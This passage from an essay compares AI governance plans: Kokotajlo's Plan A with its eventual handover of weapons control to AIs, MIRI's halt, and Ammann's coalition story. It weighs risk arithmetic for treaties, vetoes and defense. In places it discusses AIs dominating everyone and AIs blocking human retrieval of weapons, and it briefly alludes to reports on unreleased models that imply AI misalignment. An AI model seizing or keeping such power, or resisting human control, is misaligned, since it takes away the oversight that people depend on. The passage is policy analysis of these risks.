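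Kokotajlo says he might prefer a shutdown if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades. He and MIRI therefore disagree partly about how long treaties last, which is more a question about politics than about AI.

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail on the third test, although it looks strongest there because huge numbers of AIs would work on alignment. His main worry is that regulators will approve an AI they wrongly believe is safe, probably early on, while they are still learning. His second is that the deal will collapse. More time wouldn't remove the first danger unless regulators also got better at judging AIs, and the experiments on AI safety research suggest that this is hard.

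No plan passes all three tests, but some make up for the weaknesses of others. Secure software would limit the damage a hidden project could do. A deal that stopped the known projects would give defenders time to secure software, and AI labor could make both the software and the inspections cheaper. Together, these measures could plausibly reduce the annual risk a lot, but the reduction would still need a way to last after the deal ended.

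### The decisive step at the end

Plan A postpones the decisive act rather than avoiding it. It proposes giving aligned AIs the final say over the most dangerous weapons in about 2040. This looks a lot like a pivotal act, because it would be a single, probably irreversible step meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes from then on.

The postponement matters because a decade of research could make the act much safer, and its narrow scope could too. Arbital describes the central question for limited AI as which pivotal act would let people build an AI that is much safer because it does that act and not some other things. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the handover, the AIs would mainly have to refuse certain orders, but they would also have to stop anyone from taking the weapons back, which would take far more power than refusing orders.

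When to take such a step depends on how safe the world already is. Suppose ten years of gradual gains have brought the annual risk down to 0.14%, as in the last row of the first table, and a handover has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The handover lowers total risk only if the danger would otherwise last more than about 36 years. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra research lowers the 5% by more than roughly 0.14 percentage points. But if the treaty has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, and half of all collapses lead to catastrophe, the annual risk is at least 1.5%. The break-even time then falls to less than four years, so a fragile treaty gives people a reason to trust AIs sooner.

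MIRI's halt avoids a handover, but its council, technical staff and inspectors would have to keep working for as long as someone could build a dangerous AI. If researchers never solved alignment, that could be as long as civilization lasted.

These powers are more legitimate spread over many governments than held by one laboratory, because at least some of those governments answer to voters. Kokotajlo stresses that Plan A has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, monitor other countries, and argue with them about what they were doing. One critic objects that countries would have no agreed way to settle these arguments, short of destroying each other's data centers. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the warning about an AI training run might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether it is dangerous.

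In Kokotajlo's example, the United States becomes convinced that it can build superintelligence safely and goes ahead. Other countries are less sure, but they aren't alarmed enough to wreck the world economy to stop it, so they let it happen. One country has then made the decisive choice alone, even after years of shared oversight. Kokotajlo considers this much better than the present race. That is fair, since the other countries would at least have seen the evidence, though they would have had little say in the decision.

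The effect on risk depends on who has a veto. Suppose five governments judge independently whether an AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of approving a dangerous one. If all five must agree, they approve a dangerous AI about once in 3,000 cases. If any one of them can go ahead alone, there is a 67% chance that at least one approves it. If the governments relied on the same AI adviser, they would make many of the same mistakes, so requiring unanimity would reduce the risk by less than this.

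Requiring everyone's consent is a good way to keep the world from building a dangerous AI, but it is a bad rule for inspections, which need to find one that somebody is already building. MIRI's draft requires consent for inspections, and Plan A leaves each country free to approve its own AIs. A better design would let any major power demand an inspection and require approval from all of them before anyone builds a more powerful AI. But one country could then block progress forever or use inspections to harass its rivals.

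Even a well-designed group can abuse its power. The same five governments could agree to keep the benefits of AI for themselves and share the means of surveillance. Another critic of Plan A argued that the people carrying out any plan to manage AI safely could choose a version that also gives them all the power. One of the scenario's authors answered that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would still be far less bad than a single dictator. That is true and supports sharing the decisive step, but it doesn't justify being relaxed about it.

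### A story with nobody in charge

In 2026 Nora Ammann, writing with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, described a future that would need no decisive step. She is about equally worried that a single actor, human or AI, will dominate everyone else and that, if nobody dominates, competition will gradually destroy everything people value. Competition could do this because those who invest in safety or beauty fall behind those who don't. She looks for a path that avoids both outcomes, and assumes that AI will advance fairly gradually, with several strong competitors, for at least a few more years.

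Her account begins with deals that would benefit everyone but never happen because it takes too much time and money to find partners, check facts, negotiate and make sure that people keep their promises. AI can reduce both. People and AIs can then form coalitions, reach deals that used to be impractical, and spend part of the gains on defenses such as secure software and early detection of new diseases. They can spend the rest on things people want, which makes membership attractive. As a coalition gets safer and richer, others, including powerful AIs, have more reason to join it and less reason to attack it.

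If each gain did make the next one possible, the annual risk would keep falling, as in the fourth row of the first table, and nobody would need the power to impose that decline.

Several steps are doubtful. Ammann assumes that today's methods can make powerful AIs "essentially aligned", which is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face and the reports about unreleased models. She also expects rapid growth to make inequality more bearable, because if two people both double their wealth every year, the one with half as much is only a year behind. But this requires both people's wealth to grow equally fast. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy is nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start, and the United States could easily overpower China. Plan A deals with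 this by having governments limit growth, which again requires a treaty and inspectors.

The weakest step is the assumption that a coalition can afford to defend itself against outsiders. Suppose it owns 99% of the world's resources and spends a tenth of them on defense, while hostile outsiders own the other 1% and spend it all on attacks. The coalition can hold out if stopping an attack costs up to about ten times as much as launching it. If stopping it costs a thousand times as much, which is conceivable for an engineered plague, the coalition loses. Growth doesn't help if the outsiders' wealth grows at the same rate. The coalition would have to find cheaper defenses or take away the outsiders' means of attack.

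Ammann recognizes part of this problem. Her best guess is that defenders have the advantage, partly because in a vast universe it may take fewer resources to expand elsewhere than to fight. She adds that if attackers have the advantage, there may be little anyone can do, so people should act as though defenders can win. She says the main thing that could defeat her coalition is an actor with a decisive advantage over everyone else. That leaves out a group with no hope of ruling the world but the means to destroy it. Such a group has nothing to gain from trade and no interest in expanding into space.

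One reader of her story suggested a partial remedy. Countries often can't tell a rival's defenses from preparations for an attack, so they hesitate to let each other build them. If they could prove that a system was purely defensive, they could safely build many more defenses, even where attacking is somewhat cheaper. The reader accepted that some attacks may be so cheap that no defense is practical, and that people would then have to restrain the technology together or give someone central authority over it.

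This is a better fallback than acting as though defense can succeed. The coalition could leave most matters to bargaining and ban only the few technologies that nobody can defend against, perhaps including some kinds of AI. But it would have to enforce those bans on people who never joined, so even in Ammann's story, somebody would need the power to stop a dangerous project.
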